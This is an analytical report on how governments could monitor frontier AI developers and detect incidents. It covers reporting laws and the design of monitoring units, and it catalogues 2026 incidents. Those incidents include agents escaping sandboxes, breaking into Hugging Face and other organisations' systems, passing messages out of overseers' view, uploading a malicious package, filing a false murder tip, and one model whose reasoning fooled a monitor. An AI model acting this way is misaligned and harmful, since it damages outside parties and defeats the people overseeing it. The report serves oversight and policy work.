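# Institutional designs for monitoring frontier AI developers and detecting incidents

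## What is there to watch at a frontier AI developer, and who can see it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. A model that can write software, find security holes or run experiments can also do damage, whether through its own behaviour or because someone misuses or steals it. Governments and the public therefore have good reason to want to know what happens inside these companies, but mostly they can't find out. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US government helped to fund and develop many earlier technologies, whereas private companies build frontier AI and hold the critical information about it.

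An organisation that monitors a frontier AI developer can take several forms. A standing unit is a permanent team that watches one subject. A surge team forms for one crisis or investigation and then dissolves. A rotating cell is a small permanent team whose analysts are on loan from other bodies and change at fixed intervals. How well any of them can work depends on what information there is to see and who holds it.

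### From training run to release

A training run needs a very large body of text, code and images, and thousands of specialised chips. Over weeks or months, the process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a scoring system rewards success. Much of this later training is for agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own with tools such as a web browser. Developers train them in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Staff save and test intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and at some point start using the model in their own work. Release to customers, if it happens, is the last step.

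*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available exclusively for use inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts public models that staff run with wider access or weaker safety filters. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues think the period of internal use before release has shortened. They cite GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks, but concede in a footnote that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer, so the trend is a guess.

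How staff use the model in that time matters more than how long the period lasts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists "privileged tasks": AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model that does this work may have access to code, training systems and security controls that it does not have when customers use it. Delaney and colleagues see two main threats. The model may misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor may misuse it. Either could lead to sabotage of the next model's training, a cyberattack, a biological weapon, or a copy of the weights leaving the company.

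Testing a model just before release does little about any of this. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and developers' risk management, made the point early: in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the argument is that pre-release tests suit products whose harm comes through customers, and that a powerful model can do harm through theft or internal misuse without ever having a customer. Theft is the weaker half of the case for looking earlier, since Delaney and colleagues judge an internal model no easier for outsiders to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The other half has gained force. Between July and October 2026 four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half of the cases reached an outside party, by the count of a security-company executive in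 TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

### What counts as an incident

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system, or its misuse or theft, causes harm or crosses a limit set by its developer or the law. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody stopped it or by chance. Official definitions are narrower, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that they are inconsistent with one another.

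In a hypothetical case, an agent in training finds a password that an engineer left in the sandbox. Without being told to, it uses the password to log in to a software supplier's server over the internet, reads some files and stops.

Under the EU's AI Act this is probably not a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Personal data in the files might change the answer. Because nobody was hurt, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, would cover the event only if the agent had deceived its developer to get around the controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. But the event looks like a clear example of a "control incident" under the voluntary guidance that the US National Institute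 of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 16 October 2026. That term covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. If an outsider had planted the instruction on a web page that the agent read, the same login with the same harm to the supplier would not be a control incident, because the guidance treats such an action as instructed, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

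If the developer's own network filter had blocked the login, the event would have been a near miss. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect data on near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The October guidance only invites developers to share their near misses with the government.

### Four different jobs

"Oversight" of AI developers can mean testing a model, monitoring a developer, investigating an incident, or responding to an incident. Each requires different people and evidence.

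Testing a model shows, under controlled conditions, what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. In the United States, this is done by CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office inside NIST that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. (The government has since renamed it, and its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.) Its British government counterpart is UK AISI, the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes one such test. CAISI's team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about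 half the time. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. These tests are useful, but each result applies only to particular versions of a model or product and doesn't show what the company's staff are doing with the next one.

Monitoring a developer means watching the company itself between releases: which training runs are under way, what work staff hand over to unreleased models, and whether the safeguards that managers describe actually operate. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways for the US government to do this other than testing models: hold regular interviews with developers' employees, run a hotline staffed by specialists, and place resident auditors in the companies, modeled on nuclear inspectors.

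Investigators can work out what happened and why only if the records survive. The October guidance lists weights, checkpoints, the sandbox, network logs and tool calls that the system rejected as evidence to preserve. It also recommends that humans verify the key facts and that models from outside the suspect model's family cross-check them. Sidhu and colleagues add the company's internal records of who approved what and which risks managers had accepted in writing.

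Response means limiting the damage. Somebody shuts down the agent, pauses similar ones, cancels the stolen password and warns the supplier. Response can interfere with investigation, because a security team rushing to rebuild a compromised machine may wipe the evidence on it. But the team has reason to rush. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

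An institution built to test AI models may lack the means to monitor their developers. CAISI and UK AISI are testers, and neither has direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Nobody at a frontier developer has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its budget is also small, at $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, though Transformer puts the ratio nearer to one in six. An office of that size would have to become a different institution to monitor several companies around the clock.

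### Where the evidence sits

The sources of information about a frontier AI developer, ordered from outside the company to inside, are public traces, the records of cloud and infrastructure firms, the reports that the developer files, and the company's internal information.

Anyone can see public traces, which include press reports, statements by victims, the documents that developers publish with a new model, and the behaviour of released models, which any customer can test. Volunteers and international bodies collect some of this information. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development scans reputable media for reports of harm. These sources are good at catching harm when someone affected complains, but they are often late and rarely reveal events that stayed inside the developer. The date on which Anthropic's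 staff first had access to Mythos Preview, for example, became public through a document that Anthropic itself wrote. In the invented case, there is no public trace unless the supplier or the developer discloses what happened.

Cloud and infrastructure firms record how much computing a customer uses and when, which machines connect to which, and who logged in with what credential. Somani and colleagues want governments to track computing resources for this reason. The infrastructure firm is not always separate from the developer, though, since Google trains its models in its own data centres. Companies whose systems an agent accesses also have logs. The TechRadar article points out that the developer holds the agent's own trail, but the receiving system records the login where the agent can't reach it. That record is independent evidence, but the supplier's log would show only that a valid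 password came from an unfamiliar address, not that an AI agent had typed it or why. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm. Automated monitoring does not solve this problem either. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

A developer's reports give its own account of how it uses its models. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text, provide for reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In Europe, reports go to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must tell the office how they have used a model, including to build or evaluate other models, and describe their security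 measures. This is the only layer in which a public authority routinely learns about internal deployment. Its weakness is that developers write the reports themselves. Delaney and colleagues observe that developers keep significant discretion over what to include, and that the two state laws hold a company to its own plan without setting a minimum standard for that plan. The public also sees less than the regulator. There is some justification for this, since a full description of the defences against a disloyal employee would help such an employee evade them. The developer might describe the stray login in its next quarterly report, or might think it too small to mention.

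People inside the company can see the event itself. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations. Probes check the model's internal activity for patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a human. In one September case, the alert came within 15 minutes. No outside log is nearly as fast or detailed, though the figures are OpenAI's own.

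Outsiders get this level of access only if the developer agrees. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to its systems, documents and staff, would see more but would also need the developer's consent. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit such evaluators' access or dispense with them. Outsiders can also get information from employees. CSET wants employees to have a secure way to report to a government body and protection from retaliation, because ordinary whistleblower law focuses mainly on illegal acts and many of the risks in question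 don't involve any.

Records from closer to the developer's internal work are more detailed but mostly less independent. The supplier's log is trustworthy but contains little detail. The developer's transcript explains much more, but it belongs to the party with the most to lose. A monitor needs both records and the skill to compare them.

### One incident, three designs

Suppose the supplier's administrator notices the strange login the next morning (day 1) and calls the authorities. Suppose also, generously, that the developer cooperates with whoever takes up the case.

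| | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing unit | Knows which training runs are under way, suspects one of them, and rings a named contact at the developer | Short of forensic specialists; asks whether other runs use the same faulty sandbox | Checks that the developer made the repairs it promised; may by now take its word too easily |
| Surge team | Does not exist; an official has to decide that the case deserves one | Has forensic, cloud and legal specialists on site, rebuilding the agent's steps from logs and checkpoints | Has delivered its findings and dissolved; following up the repairs is somebody else's job |
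| Rotating cell | The permanent core takes the call; some analysts are three weeks into the job | An analyst on loan from a cybersecurity agency gets colleagues there to search for the same login elsewhere | The analysts of day 1 are back at their own agencies with what they learned; their successors read the file with fresh eyes and little background |

The table's entries are expectations based on how each team is set up, and real units have often fallen short of such expectations. A surge team can be the best of the three at investigating incidents, but it depends on someone else to detect them. Wasil and colleagues in effect proposed a standing unit, a permanent AI emergency office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also wanted regular drills, which would give the people called in on day 10 some idea of whom they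 would be working with.

Counting from Day 1 also favours the surge team, because Day 1 is when somebody noticed the breakout, and the supplier's administrator happened to read the log the next morning. If that had taken six weeks, the standing unit might still have learned of the breakout from its contacts inside the developer, but the surge team would have arrived to find the sandbox rebuilt and perhaps the checkpoints gone.

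## How were the AI incidents of 2026 noticed, and what must developers report?

In most of the well-documented AI incidents of 2026, the developer learned what its own agents had done only weeks or months later, often by reviewing its records. Two measures help compare the cases. The detection lag is the time from the event until the responsible body learns of it. The notification lag is the time from then until that body tells the victim or the authorities. In these incidents the responsible body is the developer, so the detection lag ends when the developer learns of the event, even if the victim knew sooner. Most of the dates come from the developers themselves.

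| Incident | Date of event | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | 9 days from the start of the attack (OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July) | None: OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day |
| OpenAI agents and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | 6 to 10 weeks (OpenAI learned of it in August, day unknown) | 10 to 40 days (OpenAI told the government on 10 September) |
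| Anthropic models breach three organisations | The earliest in April 2026, exact dates unknown | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to about 3 months | 3 days, for the two organisations it could reach |
| A fourth Anthropic breach | January 2026, day unknown | Anthropic, in August | 6 to 8 months | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini test | May 2026, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's test of Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
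| Anthropic agents submit 20 incomplete US visa applications | 19 in August of 2025 or 2026, one in May 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | 4 to 5 months for the May form; for the others 1 to 2 months, or more than a year | About 10 days |
| Anthropic model sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days | 9 days |

### Hugging Face and the alarms before it

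In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Agents running on these models escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

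Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew where it had come from. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI's own investigation began with an alert on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected odd activity on its internal infrastructure, which agents were by then attacking. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI made the matter public on 21 July. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the lag would probably have been longer than nine days, although Hugging Face had the server name and might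 have traced the intrusion to OpenAI unaided.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software service and some reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and made repairs. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

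Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as failures to act, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review can't establish why the signals didn't lead to an earlier response.

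The nine days in the table therefore understate the delay. They run from the start of the attack to the day OpenAI connected it with its agents, which was about eight weeks after the first sighting in late May. OpenAI's instruments worked on 27 June, but the people who read them misjudged what they saw.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude, the company's family of models, could have reached the internet. Staff began reading the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in test environments from an outside contractor, Irregular,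 where the model had internet access by mistake, despite instructions stating that it had none.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, though in the most serious case the model had accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry of Python software, did automatically remove a malicious package about an hour after a model uploaded it, by which time the package had run on 15 machines. The removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic, which learned of the package weeks or months later from its own transcripts.

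The search also missed a case. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, staff found a set from runs that had internet access without their knowledge, including one with a breach from January. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

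That is only partly reassuring. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the malicious package. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor too. The large search did catch that case, but an AI reviewer that a transcript can mislead is a weaker guarantee than the figure of 481 million suggests.

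In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's own account supports this criticism of its past monitoring. The company began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it lists real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs among the things that would have exposed the problem sooner. It has since built live monitors that reliably catch these behaviours in its tests, but those tests used cases the company already knew about.

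Anthropic then looked for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways that nobody intended. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it landed on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders, invented a sighting and submitted the form. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the department's spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it. The filter made this a near miss, but it did not alert anyone at the department to the incident. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable" in a statement carried by The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

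The visa applications came to light in the same way. The State Department, which had processed none of them, heard about them on 8 October. Sources disagree on the year of the 19 August forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts them in 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in 2026. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but its article cites a State Department official. If the earlier year is correct, the detection lag was over 13 months, the longest of all. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably spots such behaviour.

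A comparable OpenAI case involved the Australian Medicare portal. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* counts break-ins at Australian and American government websites among the earlier incidents with the company's models. The Australian government heard of the Medicare incident between ten days and nearly six weeks after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of it.

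MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* summarises a news report, based on anonymous sources, that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and altered another company's internal systems. Meta blamed the contractor Irregular, and Irregular said that the same configuration problem had exposed Anthropic's models. If so, one contractor's mistake led to incidents at two developers, and a team assigned to only one of them would have had trouble seeing the connection.

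### Who notices first

When we know who discovered an incident, it was usually the developer, reading old transcripts. The victims of Anthropic's breaches noticed nothing, and neither did the police or the State Department. The exception was Hugging Face, which suffered by far the largest intrusion. Other outsiders have occasionally been the first to notice an incident. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. UK AISI reported an incident from its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

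Whoever runs the agents is better placed than the victim to notice a small incident, because they have the transcripts. Every public web form attracts spam and half-finished applications, and every server sees strangers trying weak passwords, so a small incident doesn't stand out to the victim. A victim can be expected to notice an attacker who spends three days in its production systems, but can hardly be expected to notice a single odd form.

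The lags also depend heavily on when somebody decides to search. Anthropic found three incidents in a day once a competitor's announcement prompted it to look. The oldest had been in its files since April. The request for transcripts from METR then led to the discovery of the January breach, which prompted the wider search.

The table includes only incidents that somebody discovered. Anthropic accounts for half of the rows at least partly because it searched hard and published the results. A developer that had never read its transcripts would have no rows. The lags also skew short, because an August 2026 event that was public by October can't have gone undetected for more than about two months, and August events that will take a year to surface are still missing. Some cases may also be misclassified. A company that noticed a break-in but couldn't trace it would have recorded an ordinary cyberattack.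 If the intruder was an AI agent, the count omits both the incident and the victim's detection of it. The pattern therefore supports claims about how known incidents were discovered, but not estimates of how many incidents occurred or what share the victims noticed.

A second party could search the same transcripts without knowing what the first had found, and comparing the two lists would bring us closer to such an estimate. If the lists mostly overlapped, few incidents would probably remain undiscovered. METR's agreement with Anthropic might allow something similar, since it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement.

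### What the law makes a developer report

Three bodies of law require developers to report incidents to a public authority, or soon will.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, an appropriate authority |
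| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, as the governor announced at signing | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market-surveillance authorities |
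| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 10 and 15 days as above; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident that California recognises. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. In the third, the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round the controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50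 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

None of the 2026 incidents in the table is known to have injured anyone, so in practice only the deception clause could have brought any of them under the two state laws.

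Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets graded deadlines for reporting incidents involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models fall under a different article, which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines in days for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined.

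Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two cosponsors from each party. This was two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the bill grew out of an older draft, the Great American AI Act. MINT Research reports that the sponsors list incident reporting, independent audits and published risk-management frameworks among the duties that would vary with a developer's size. They also want a uniform national standard. The older draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and in June a coalition of groups asked Congress to drop that block but keep the audit provisions. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duties would apply only if it became law. If a national standard does displace the state laws, its definition of an incident will matter more than California's.

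Meanwhile, federal and state authorities have improvised. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI announced on 4 October 2026, has said that prompt disclosure is compulsory and plans reporting protocols, but it has not said what happens to a company that does not disclose. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states have told the company to preserve its documents. These are ordinary prosecutors' powers, and they are useful only after a case becomes public.

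### Two incidents against the rules

Whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident depends largely on whether the agents deceived the company. They got round OpenAI's controls and coordinated in a place where it wasn't looking, but OpenAI could reply that they exploited software faults and deceived nobody. It would find it harder to rely on the exception for tests, because the evaluation asked the agents to hack a practice target and was not designed to make them evade OpenAI. The episode must also demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did. A cautious lawyer would advise OpenAI to report, though the company would have a respectable defence if it chose not to.

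If a report was due, OpenAI had 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, to file it. New York's 72-hour limit would have made the deadline 23 July, had the law been in force. The EU code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach, which gives 25 July. But the AI Act governs models on the European market, so the duty applies more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial product, than to the prototype, which was not but did more of the damage. Article 73 would not have applied, since neither model was running as a high-risk system.

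Anthropic's three breaches make a weaker case under the state laws. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done or to evade oversight, and without deception, nothing in SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers the breaches. If they had counted, the deadlines, measured from 24 July, would have been 8 August under SB 53 (15 days) and 27 July under the RAISE Act (72 hours). The EU code is the most likely of the rules to apply because it doesn't require deception, and its five-day deadline would have been 29 July. But Anthropic might argue that the code doesn't cover tests before release, or that the breaches were not serious enough.

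Both companies disclosed their incidents sooner than California would have required. OpenAI went public a day after it had traced the attack, and Anthropic told the victims after three days and the public after six. The statutory deadlines would have changed little or nothing in these two cases. They could matter a good deal with a developer less willing to disclose, or in a case like the Medicare portal, where OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the government, although SB 53 probably does not cover that case. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the victim. A data-breach law may require it when personal data leak, but it would not have helped the Philadelphia police.

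The alarm of 27 June is a more revealing test of the deadlines. If what the agents had done by then was reportable, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, in time for someone outside the company to ask questions. But the staff on call had concluded that the evaluation could continue, so they probably would not have seen a reason to notify the state.

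### A wider definition of "incident"

A rule that left less to the judgement of the people on call might have done better. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed one for the United States. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would support a broad claim, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat, with narrower claims backed by test results. One narrower claim might be that the system can't help a technically able person without security training to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case.

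An event counts even if it harms nobody, so near misses are included. The developer must tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event. The agency can coordinate an emergency effort to contain the damage. It then investigates, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and can require improvements from every relevant developer, including those that had no incident.

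Ortega defends each part by citing an American precedent in nuclear power, aviation or research on dangerous organisms. He argues that these fields resemble frontier AI because the worst case could kill thousands of people within months. He granted in 2025 that the public systems of the time posed little such danger, and based his argument on the trend. The analogy is imperfect because the authorities can detect a plane crash without a report, while most of the incidents of 2026 were harder to notice. They more closely resemble near misses in aviation, which the authorities depend on crews to report.

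As written, the proposal would not have fully covered the Hugging Face attack, because it applies only to publicly deployed systems. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use. If OpenAI had done so, its case would surely have claimed that agents could not leave the sandbox. When the internal team saw agents on the internet in late May, that would have counted as an incident regardless of how important anyone thought it was, and OpenAI would have had to report it within a day, about six weeks before the attack. This is an advantage over SB 53, under which the same observation would lead to an argument about catastrophic risk.

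Requiring developers to report anything that weakens a claim in their safety case would produce a great many reports, because any newly published way around a model's safeguards weakens some claim in some developer's case. An office with CAISI's budget could not read them properly. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, because a vague case is hard to weaken. Someone would have to judge the cases before release and send back the evasive ones.

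A more basic objection to all of these rules is that their deadlines run from discovery, so they are useless for incidents the developer has not noticed. In Philadelphia, 81 days passed between the false tip and the call to the police, and Anthropic did not know about the incident for the first 72. Ortega's 24-hour deadline would have reduced the total to 73 days. The developer did not know about the January breach for at least six months, so a 24-hour deadline would hardly have shortened the overall delay.

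A report can help other developers find similar incidents, although the objection is right about the incident being reported. Anthropic found its three breaches because OpenAI had announced a similar incident two days before Anthropic began looking. Other developers must hear of a report for it to have this effect, but California keeps its reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. The agency in Ortega's proposal could require every developer to check for a fault that one of them had reported. He also suggests that users and companies that build on a model might report incidents, which would help with released products but hardly at all with a developer's internal tests.

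Reporting deadlines that run from discovery may make things worse by giving developers a reason not to look for incidents. After Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and published what it found, the police rebuked it and the White House demanded immediate transparency. A developer that had not searched would have had no findings to report or explain. The obvious remedy is to require developers to keep the transcripts of agents that could have reached the internet, search them at fixed intervals, and let an outsider test the search by planting a few known cases. Neither SB 53 nor Ortega's 24-hour rule requires this.

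## What does a permanent unit with a single subject do well, and how has it failed?

Several of the incidents of 2026 came to light only because a competitor's announcement or a request for documents led somebody to search old records. A permanent unit searches all the time, and its staff follow their subject through long quiet periods so that they can recognise a change. American intelligence officers worked out much of the method during the Cold War. Cynthia Grabo, an analyst who spent most of her career watching for a Soviet attack, described it in a classified handbook in the early 1970s. An abridged version, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002.

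### The working method

A government unit that watches a single frontier developer first needs a question that evidence can answer. "Is this company safe?" is too broad, because almost anything could count for or against it. Grabo and her colleagues asked whether the Soviet Union or its allies were about to take hostile military action. The equivalent for a developer might be whether the company is giving any unreleased model more freedom than its controls can handle. This question leaves out a good deal, including theft of the weights by a foreign government. The unit should say so in writing, because readers may otherwise take its silence about theft as reassurance.

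The analysts then record what normal activity looks like. If a developer loses eight safety researchers in three months, the unit can conclude little until it knows how many usually leave, how big the team is and whether a rival has been hiring. A baseline is harder to set for an AI company than for an army in barracks, because the company's computing capacity, its staff and the abilities of its models all grow quickly, so the unit has to record rates of change as well as levels. If capacity has doubled every year, another doubling over a year is ordinary, but a doubling in one quarter needs an explanation.

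The unit then needs a list of what it must know to answer its question. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a long list of this kind in August 2026. It includes how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI models rather than people, how often a human reviews each type of task that staff delegate to a model, and how far the models in internal use outperform the public ones. IFP wants developers to publish this information voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate for most of it. American law requires developers to disclose very little of it today, so a unit would have to ask them for most of it.

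Each item on the list needs an analyst who is responsible for it and, where possible, one source that the developer doesn't control. For five of the subjects that such a unit would follow, the result might look like this:

| Subject | Normal activity to record | What the unit must know | Source inside the developer | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Chips and power in use, and how fast they grow | The split between training, customers and internal research | Records of computing use | Cloud firms, power suppliers, satellite images |
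| Internal use of unreleased models | Usual time from first internal use to release | What each model may do without human approval | Access logs, interviews with staff | Almost none |
| Safety policy | The current text and every earlier version | Who approved a change, and whether practice had changed already | Drafts and records of approval | Saved copies of the published versions |
| Staff departures | Usual turnover in each team | Who has left the teams that control internal models, and why | Personnel records | Former employees, public career profiles |
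| Incident filings | Usual number and type of reports | Which events the developer decided not to report | Internal incident records | Victims, infrastructure firms, the authority that receives the reports |

The weakest entry in the table is in the row that matters most to the question. A unit without access to the company could learn a fair amount about its buildings and chips, and something about who had resigned, but next to nothing about what its unreleased models were allowed to do. With "almost none" written in the table, the unit's readers can at least see which of its judgements depend on the developer's own claims.

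The analysts log information as it arrives, recording the date of each event, the date the unit heard of it and the source. They add corrections without overwriting earlier entries. Grabo valued chronologies because a fact that looks trivial on the day it arrives can look different in sequence. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI, the on-call staff and the incident responders each handled one of the warnings. Anyone who had seen all three together on 6 July would have had good reason to call OpenAI before it resumed its cyber evaluations the next day.

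The log soon becomes too long for an outsider to read, so the unit also maintains a current assessment of about a page. In it, the unit answers its question with a probability, explains what has changed since the last version, and names the evidence that would change the answer. For the imaginary developer, it might put the chance that some model already has too much freedom at 15%, up from 10% a month earlier, because staff have stopped requiring human approval for one class of task and the company hasn't explained why. The number is a rough judgement, but it is easier for a reader to dispute than a phrase like "concerns remain". The unit would also agree in advance which signs should worry it.

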